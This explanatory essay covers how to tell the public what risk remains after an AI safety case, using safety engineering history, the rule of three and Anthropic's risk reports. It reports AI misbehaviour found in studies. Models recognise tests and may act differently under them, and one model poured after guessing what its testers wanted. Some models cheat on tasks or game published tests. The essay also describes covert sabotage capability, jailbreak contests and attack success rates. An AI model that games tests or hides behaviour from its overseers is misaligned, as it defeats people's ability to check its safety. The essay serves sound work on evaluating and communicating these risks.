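# Explaining to the public what risk remains after an AI safety case

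## What a safety case is, and who needs to understand the risk it leaves

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades, and in the past few years some companies that build the most capable AI models have begun writing similar documents about them. No safety case shows that the risk is zero, and most of the people who bear the remaining risk don't have the time or training to read the document and judge it. Someone else, such as a company spokesperson, regulator or reporter, has to explain that risk to them.

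Safety cases and risk reports rely on evaluations, which test what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will do if someone tries hard enough to make it. An evaluation produces a result, such as a failure rate, but doesn't establish whether that result is good enough. In a safety case, the developer argues for an answer to that question. A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the risk its systems pose, whether or not the developer concludes that they are safe.

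### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about non-prescription medicines in its app. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The *claim* in the assistant's safety case is that at most 10 in every 10,000 answers will contain advice that could seriously hurt a customer who follows it. The main *safeguard* is a filter, a second program that checks each answer before the customer sees it. If an answer looks dangerous, the filter holds it back and passes the question to a pharmacist. The *evidence* is an evaluation in which pharmacists asked the assistant 10,000 questions and found 40 dangerous answers. The filter stopped 36 of them, so 4 would have reached a customer.

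The *argument* links that result to the claim. Four is below ten, and the gap leaves room for luck in the sample, because an assistant with a true rate of 9 in 10,000 would do this well only about one time in twenty. The *assumptions* are what must be true for the argument to work, such as that customers ask the sort of question the pharmacists asked and that the chain does not later switch to a different model.

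A critic of the case looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would break a step of the argument. For example, the pharmacists may have spelled every drug name correctly, while customers will misspell some. If the assistant confuses misspelled medicines, the test result of 4 in 10,000 is little guide to how the app will perform. Such a doubt can sharply lower the assessors' confidence without changing the risk figure they state. Ten in 10,000 is a level of risk, and confidence is how strongly the assessors believe their claim about that level.

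Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sort the same contents under four headings: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, with safeguards and assumptions under scope. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) They say the writer must start by presuming that the system is unsafe and must argue about outcomes, so it is not enough to show that the developer followed the best testing methods. They also sketch a safety case for a current AI model, only to show the form. Its objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below 1 in 10 million, and its argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm even if it tries. Nobody can count events that rare the way the pharmacists counted bad answers, so this case depends much more on its argument and assumptions.

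### From reactors to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The railways followed after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Before safety cases, being safe had often meant following set rules on product design. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator chooses how to meet it and has to justify that choice. This suits industries where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the rules.

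*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) brought the method to AI from six British industries. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme that same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this history from the perspective of safety engineering and criticises how AI researchers have used the method. In safety engineering, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly used safety cases to justify release, writing them once the model exists and basing them on the failure of tests to find dangerous behaviour. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing was one step among many. The difference matters to anyone explaining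 an AI safety case in plain words, because "we looked and found nothing alarming" is a weaker statement than "we built it so that this is unlikely to happen", and listeners used to hearing about aircraft may mistake the first for the second.

### Does arguing for safety bias the writers?

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the original manufacturers had taken four years to produce and charged several hundred thousand pounds for, but very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the inquiry into the loss, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed off the case at a PowerPoint session with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, not properly dealt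 with. He found that the writers of this and other military safety cases generally set out to show that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and so produced "self-fulfilling prophesies". He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", though he called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence later reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

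This fault is called confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases, includes it among her objections, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her work. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

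The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applies the objection to AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*. He writes that asking researchers to argue that a model is safe makes them think like advocates, and that the effect is worse when everyone knows the company would probably go ahead even if the argument failed. He would rather have companies publish a risk report that compiles the evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and risks that the evidence cannot rule out.

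Greenblatt himself raises a serious objection to this. Evidence about AI risk is sparse, and the companies can choose not to look for more. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if the developer carries the burden of proof, but it can seem like permission to continue if the question becomes whether anyone has compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden, but he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and he doubts that "this safety case was poorly done" would alarm anyone enough to act. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already requires its writers to gather evidence of risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint is therefore about how the AI field has borrowed the method.

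Anthropic has moved towards risk reports. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that in other industries the term "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have, so the company chose a weaker term. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite of its safety policy gives a different reason in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down, and the employee felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. The company can publish a risk report without concluding that it has met any standard.

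It is hard to say how much the format matters. Greenblatt reasons from how researchers are likely to behave and has no comparison of teams who wrote up the same evidence in both formats. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work at all, although most practitioners think they do. Some of the pressure to find a product safe also remains when the document's title changes. A company still loses money if its own staff find its product too dangerous to sell, and the Centre for the Governance of AI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Bowman describes Anthropic's first risk report as a 60-page document on why the risk is very low, so the title is not a reliable guide to the contents. Whoever explains one of these documents has to check what its writers actually argue. If they report only that they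 found no strong evidence of danger, it is wrong to tell the public that the company has shown its model is safe.

### What remains after the safeguards

Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for every safeguard, including the risk that the safety argument is wrong. It has three parts, which behave differently.

Some of the remaining risk is harm that the assessors know their safeguards miss. If the pharmacy's assistant gives 50,000 answers a month and 4 in 10,000 are dangerous, about 20 dangerous answers will reach customers every month. The chain can count this harm, publish the count and decide whether the harm is acceptable.

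Some of the remaining risk is harm that nobody foresaw. A customer might forward an answer to a cousin abroad, where the same brand name covers a different drug. Nobody on the team thought of this, so no test question covered it and the figure of 4 in 10,000 doesn't include it. The assessors can say that such harms are possible and what they will do when one occurs, but they cannot honestly say how often to expect them.

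The rest comes from errors in the argument, as with the misspelled drug names. AI adds a troublesome source of such error called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may change how the model behaves, so good results may show only how it acts when it detects a test.

When the estimated risk is very small, the possibility that the argument is wrong can add more risk than the estimate itself. Suppose the writers of a safety case estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error then contributes a yearly risk of 1 in a million, ten times their estimate.

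### One company's share and the industry's total

A developer can describe the remaining risk in absolute or marginal terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes absolute risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". Marginal risk is what the developer's models add to the risk that other companies' models would pose anyway. For example, a chatbot adds little marginal risk if a would-be poisoner can get the same help from four others.

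The risk that one company adds can be much smaller than the total risk. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, which together create a 1.1% yearly chance of some catastrophe. If any one company withdrew, the chance would fall to 1.0%, so each can truthfully say that it adds 0.1 percentage points. Those five statements add up to 0.5 points, less than half of the total, and none of the companies has mentioned the other 0.6 points. If all five withdrew, the chance of a catastrophe from these models would be zero.

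Anthropic defends taking competitors into account by arguing that if a cautious company stops alone, the least careful companies may set the pace. Its policy also commits it to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. When reasoning about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy requires approval from the company's board and an oversight trust. The absolute and marginal figures can both be correct, but a spokesperson who gives the marginal figure without labelling it is describing only the risk one company adds, when many listeners wanted to know about the risk from AI as a whole.

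### Who has to decide what

Habli and colleagues include "the general public whose safety is at stake" among the audiences for their work. Members of that public face quite different decisions, and what they need to know depends on which decision they face.

| Audience | What they have to decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Whether to use the system, for which tasks, and what to double-check | How often it fails on tasks like theirs, and which failures the safeguards miss |
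| Bystanders, who never chose the system | Whether to object, take precautions or seek redress | How harm could reach them, and who answers for it |
| Voters | Which rules and which oversight to support | The total risk from the industry, and how far rules could lower it |
| Jurors | Whether a company took reasonable care | What the company knew at the time, which doubts it had on file, and what else it could have done |
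| Journalists | Whether there is a story, how to put it, and whom to ask | What the claim covers, who checked it, and what has changed since the last one |

The pharmacy's figure of 4 in 10,000 helps a customer with a headache but tells a voter almost nothing useful. A juror may care less about the figure than about an e-mail from before the launch that raised the problem of misspelled names. What each group already believes is a separate question, which researchers can study with the mental models method by comparing lay beliefs with what specialists know.

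None of these people can check most of the evidence themselves, so each must also decide how much to trust those who did. Trust is informed when it rises and falls with the strength of the evidence for safety, and manufactured when it comes from presentation, whatever the evidence shows.

Few studies have tested how lay people read AI safety cases. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) deals with whether decision-makers understand the cases they receive. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports a survey of lay people's views on how far testing can prevent harm, but respondents were not given a safety case to read. Work on self-driving cars is further along. A British specification requires organisations that run trials to publish an accessible version of their safety case, and the transport research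 company TRL wrote one for trials in London, the *SMLL Abridged Safety Case for automated public road trials London*. For the UK Department for Transport, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues have studied public views of the legal requirement that such cars be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. Much of the experimental work on explaining leftover risk comes from medicine, climate, radon and nuclear safety, and its findings remain hypotheses about AI until someone tests them there.

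## Establishing what the evidence supports before saying anything

Someone who has to explain an AI safety case usually starts after testing has ended, and may get only a one-line summary such as "no dangerous behaviour observed". That summary can be true and still support very little. How much it supports depends on how many tests the developer ran, how closely they resembled real use, how hard the testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, whether the tests are still hard enough for current models, whether the model could tell it was being tested, and whether anyone has changed the model since.

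### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests on an AI model and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails rarely can pass every test by luck. Statisticians calculate an upper limit for the rate, usually the highest rate at which the model would still have a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

If the model fails each test with probability p, it passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the tests are also independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest plausible failure rate is the one that makes this probability 5%:

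(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule comes from medicine, where researchers use it to bound the rate of side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature back to 1975.

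The bound for 3,000 clean tests is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. A communicator could truthfully say, "We ran 3,000 tests and saw no failures. If more than 1 use in 1,000 went wrong, we would very probably have seen at least one failure, but a lower rate could still mean thousands of failures a day."

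*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, on the rate of harmful responses. A model that produced something harmful for 1 prompt in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of a clean result. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 95%.

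Kaur's audit suggests that benchmarks can detect relatively common harms. A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful responses to 299 prompts, and seven of the eight test sets in the audit are at least that long. Benchmarks are much less informative about rare harms. If one of two candidate models has twice the harm rate of the other, and that higher rate is below roughly 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests would not halve the odds that the tested model is the riskier one. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

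Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a partial solution. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then forecast what will happen at a larger scale from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. At that ratio, 3,000 tests would support a forecast for 3 million queries, which is about seven hours of use at 10 million queries a day.

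### What the rule of three takes for granted

The bound of 3/n holds only if the tests are independent, the test questions are a fair sample of real ones, the scoring catches every failure, and the model stays the same. Developers rarely meet all of these conditions.

Test writers often produce many variations on one prompt, and a model that handles one variation well will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

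It also matters what the developer counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on an older model, Claude 2, which recorded harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers collected five answers to each prompt but counted only how many prompts produced a harmful answer. Users receive individual answers, and nobody can work out the rate of harmful answers from the published figures. Repeating each prompt matters because one that fails one time in twenty will usually pass if the tester asks once. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers put the same prompts to a small Google model repeatedly, and about 5.5% of the answers were failures even at the setting that makes its output least random.

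The definition of "failure" can also change the total. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, as in the example above, under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus any other failure to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. A communicator who doesn't know which definition the testers used cannot say what kinds of failures the 10,000 a day would be.

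The rule does not hold for attackers. An ordinary user's question is something like a random draw from all the questions people ask, but an attacker looks for a question that works, learns from each refusal, and reuses or shares whatever succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports on a contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models to try to break their safeguards. They succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, averaging 133 breaks each, so the attempts were far from independent.

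Attacks on the most resistant model in the contest succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the attempts were independent. Testers who play the attacker can't count every message as a separate test, because their messages aren't independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial.

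### Tests that are unlike real use, too gentle or too old

A test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kind of question the testers asked. The assistant could still fail often on other kinds, such as those with the misspelled medicine names. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are poor, because they imitate attackers and the real queries were mostly ordinary. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. The pharmacy chain could say: "We tested the assistant on questions that our pharmacists wrote. We don't yet know how well it handles questions as customers type them."

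Test results for dangerous abilities depend heavily on the testers' effort. A model may fail to plan a cyberattack on the first request and succeed once someone gives it better instructions, more time or the right software. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that developers who hope to find no danger may choose test tasks that make the ability hard to see. Their checklist for developers includes the example of a team that notices its task is unusually difficult and replaces it with an easier one.

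The best check on effort is a positive control, which means trying the same method on a model known to have the ability. Suppose the method brings out the ability in 90% of models that have it and gives a false alarm for 10% of those that don't. A single negative result then cuts the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of nine. If the false alarm rate is 85%, it cuts them by only a third. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their methods succeed on them. With that figure, a spokesperson could say, "Our testers spent three weeks trying to get the model to do this and failed. The same methods worked on nine out of ten models that we know can do it." Without it, the spokesperson could say only the first sentence, which is much weaker evidence on its own.

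Tests also become less informative over time. Once every new model gets full marks on a test of laboratory knowledge, the test can no longer support a claim that a model lacks that knowledge, or show how much more it knows. Safety tests can also become less informative if their prompts are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. A model may then learn to refuse those wordings but still answer the same request in the past tense, in another language or as part of a role-play. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the published tests of alignment (whether a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend). A truthful sentence about a test that has become uninformative would be: "Almost every new model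 passes the standard test, so this model's pass means little."

### Models that can tell they are in a test

Evaluation awareness makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. It used 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models questions such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

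These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on how often a model would notice without prompting, and they didn't measure whether models act on what they notice. A model could also answer the questions dishonestly and seem less aware than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

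The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots in hazardous tasks. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of episodes, compared with 39% when its reasoning showed no suspicion. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. If this holds more widely, simulated tests make models look safer than they are. But *SayDo* found no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then guessed that the testers wanted it to pour, and poured. The models may also have been responding to danger rather than to the suspected test, since a task that looks like a test may simply look more dangerous.

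METR, an independent evaluator, thought evaluation awareness might have weakened one of Anthropic's alignment assessments, but weeks of public use without a major incident made METR more confident in the overall conclusion. Real use is valuable evidence because the model is less likely to take it for a test. It would be wrong to tell the public that a model fakes good behaviour when the evidence shows only that it can recognise tests. A fair sentence would be: "The model behaved well in our tests, but it can often tell when it is being tested, so we are less sure it will behave as well in real use."

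### Results that belong to an earlier version

A test result describes one version of a system, and AI companies replace versions quickly. Gray Swan has published 78 reports, each on a single model release. In November 2026, it reported on two Google models six days apart. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated on ordinary tasks in 18.6% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A journalist who quoted either figure for "Gemini 4" could be wrong about the other model by more than a factor of two.

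The system can also change while the model's name stays the same. A developer may adjust the filter, connect the model to the internet or let it remember earlier conversations, and outsiders may find ways to make it more capable. Barrett and colleagues list "limited visibility on model enhancements" among the defeaters for the cyber safety case they studied. A developer that has changed the system without retesting it should tell the public, "These results are for the version we tested in March, and we have not repeated the tests since we changed it."

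### Small doubts add up

A conclusion that depends on every piece of evidence can be shaky even when each piece looks strong. Barrett and colleagues showed this for a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that if someone used the AI for a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the AI offline within seven days. That claim depends on three others: that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and that the AI goes offline within one day after that.

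Seven things have to be right for the conclusion to hold: the evidence for each of the three claims, the reasoning from each piece of evidence to its claim, and the reasoning from the three claims to the conclusion. If these parts are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. To reach 95% overall with equal confidence in every part, the assessors need about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

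A second method adds up the doubts. Seven equal doubts total 5% only if each is about 0.7%, which again requires 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be extremely hard to reach for any of these claims, and the full safety case has many more parts. They also tried illustrative confidence values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, with some further doubt about the reasoning. Overall confidence was 20% when they multiplied the confidence values and zero when they added the doubts.

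Here, the parts are independent if a failure in one makes failure in the others no more likely. Barrett and colleagues doubt that this is true of their example, since the same team and budget may be behind the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. If an overstretched team would fail at all three, multiplying the confidence in each part counts one weakness three times. The right overall confidence is then higher than the product, but never higher than the confidence in the weakest part. They also list independence as an assumption of the second method, but adding the doubts gives a minimum overall confidence that holds however the parts are related.

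They also point out that a careful safety case that spells out more steps scores lower than a careless one that skips them, because every added claim adds some doubt. Their fragment also contains no backup arguments, and a second, different argument for the same claim could raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, advise caution with absolute figures and would use them mainly for less critical systems. A single overall percentage, high or low, is therefore a poor choice for a public statement. A communicator learns more by asking which part the assessors doubt most and what would happen if it failed.

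### When the calculation itself may be wrong

As the earlier example of a 1-in-10-million estimate showed, a possible error in the argument can outweigh a very small risk figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

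P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it states a risk of 1 in a million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of a serious flaw in the argument and that, if there is one, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 20,000. This is 50 times the stated risk, and 98% of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. More precise work on the original calculation would change almost nothing.

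Serious flaws in expert arguments are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

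A close parallel to an AI safety case concerns the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Its safety report drew on an analysis that put the risk of producing a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the planets and stars we can see. Five years after the collider started, two researchers pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than the report assumed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year. The experts who approved the report had missed the flaw, although it did no harm.

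The last two inputs, the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, are guesses. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have accurate values for them, and the values chosen greatly affect the result. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a risk of 1 in 10,000 if there is one, the overall risk is about 1 in 500,000, but with 10% and 1 in 100, it is about 1 in 1,000.

They reply that crude estimates are enough to show whether the stated figure is credible. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the total risk more than doubles unless the risk given a flaw is 1 in 50,000 or lower, and the report would need an argument for that. Someone who quotes 1 in a million without correction is also guessing, because they assume that errors add no risk. The objection does show that the communicator shouldn't announce 1 in 20,000 as the true risk. It would be better to say, "The company calculates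 a risk of 1 in a million, but the chance that the calculation is wrong matters more than that number, and nobody can measure that chance well."

Ord and colleagues also consider whether the uncertainty might just as well lower the risk. For middling risks it might, but an estimate of 1 in a million can fall only slightly, while it can rise a great deal. The correction also matters little for common risks: if a report puts the chance of some harm at 10%, a small allowance for errors might make it 10.001%.

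A second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first can help. If each has an independent 5% chance of a flaw, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the total in the example falls from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 290,000. This independence is hard to get for AI. If a model recognises ten evaluations as tests and behaves accordingly, all ten can mislead in the same way, so they may not amount to ten separate pieces of evidence. Kaur's mathematical version of this point is that when every result depends on a single decision by the model about how to behave in tests, the results together can't provide more information than that decision carries.

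### What to find out before drafting

Most of the questions below come from a reporting template that Kaur drew up for developers. The second column answers them for the invented pharmacy assistant, with a few new details. In practice, some answers will be missing. Cotra complains that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. A communicator who can't get an answer should record it as unknown rather than guess.

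| What to find out | The pharmacy's answer |
|---|---|
| Which system, use and setting the claim covers | Answers about non-prescription medicines in the chain's app |
| What counted as a failure, and who judged it | Advice that could seriously hurt a customer who follows it, as judged by pharmacists |
| How many tests there were, in what unit, and how many failed | 10,000 questions, each asked once; 4 dangerous answers got past the filter |
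| How many uses the result will apply to | 50,000 answers a month, so about 20 dangerous ones at the tested rate |
| How the tests differed from real use, including attacks | No misspelled names, and nobody tried to trick the assistant |
| Whether the same method finds the problem where it is known to exist | Unknown; nobody planted dangerous answers to see whether the pharmacists would notice |
| Whether the model could tell that it was in a test | Unknown |
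| What has changed since the tests | Nothing yet, but the chain plans to switch models in spring |
| Which step the assessors doubt most, and whether a separate argument supports it | That the test questions resemble customers' questions; no separate argument |

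## One company's risk rating, from the argument to the headlines

Most people learn about an AI risk assessment through a phrase such as "very low", usually in a news story, and never see the tests and assumptions behind it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published enough of these phrases for readers to trace one from the argument behind it to the headlines about it. The phrase describes the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting in ways their developer did not intend. Anthropic called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" in October 2025 and was calling it "low" by August 2026.

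### Phrases without numbers

The first rating came from a practice run. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk "very low". Sabotage risk here means the chance that the model would, on its own initiative, do something that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. The team was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Their published summary puts no number on "very low". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains the phrase as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions, which leaves open what "significant" means.

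The first full report under the company's new safety policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, rates four risks in a summary table:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| AI helps someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
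| AI helps someone make a new type of chemical or biological weapon | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

The summary gives no number or scale for these phrases, so it isn't clear whether "very low" is a lower grade than "very low but not negligible" or just shorthand for it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published the same month about Claude Opus 4.6, uses both phrases for the same risk. Just below the February table, the company sums up all four ratings as "low". Someone who read only that sentence, and then read in August that the misalignment risk was "low", would have seen no change.

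The two February documents do contain numbers, but none for how likely sabotage is. One number describes the scale of sabotage that worries Anthropic, which is enough to raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Another comes from a check on whether training might encourage a model to seek power. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score its training tasks from 0 to 100 for this danger, and no task that it managed to score got more than 18. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, by contrast, set a probability limit of 1 in 10 million a year, which a critic could at least dispute.

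The wording also did not closely follow changes in the risk. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its much more capable Claude Mythos Preview posed a higher misalignment risk than earlier models, but still called the risk very low. In the system card (the technical report published with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) described the risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then deliberately raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later.

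### How the August argument works

The February case for a "very low" rating rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4.6: that models trained in the company's usual way were relatively unlikely to develop dangerous goals, that an assessment had found no sign of such goals in this model, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment. Anthropic thought that none of these was enough alone. It also warned that it could not rely on its experience with past models for all future ones, because the argument depended on each new model being much like the last.

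Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which runs to 186 pages, has a more formal argument. It covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, and divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind the company has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across many situations, so testers would have a good chance of meeting it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances that tests might miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

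risk = likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The company adds up the three products. It fills in the factors with words instead of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood and harm | Would safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely; no separate rating for harm | Somewhat likely |
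| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

The phrase "very unlikely" in the second row is based on four lines of evidence. Anthropic judges that none of them alone supports a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and that two of them, on deliberately misaligned experimental models and on the training process, support only "somewhat unlikely". The four together could support a stronger conclusion if they were independent, but the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment tests both assume that a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment.

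That assumption is the report's first claim, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is an ability to undermine the checks that people use to catch bad behaviour, for example by planning something without any trace of it in the model's written reasoning. An invented example for the second row of the table shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of hidden pervasive misalignment, a 1 in 20 chance that it would lead to a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, and a 2 in 5 chance that the safeguards fail. The risk is then

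0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. Now suppose models are good at hiding. Clean tests then provide less reassurance, so the first figure might rise to 5 in 100, and the safeguards might fail 9 times in 10. The risk becomes 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 1 in 440. One wrong assumption has changed two factors at once and made the risk 11 times higher. Anthropic lists stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and more evaluation awareness than it believes, among the argument's limitations.

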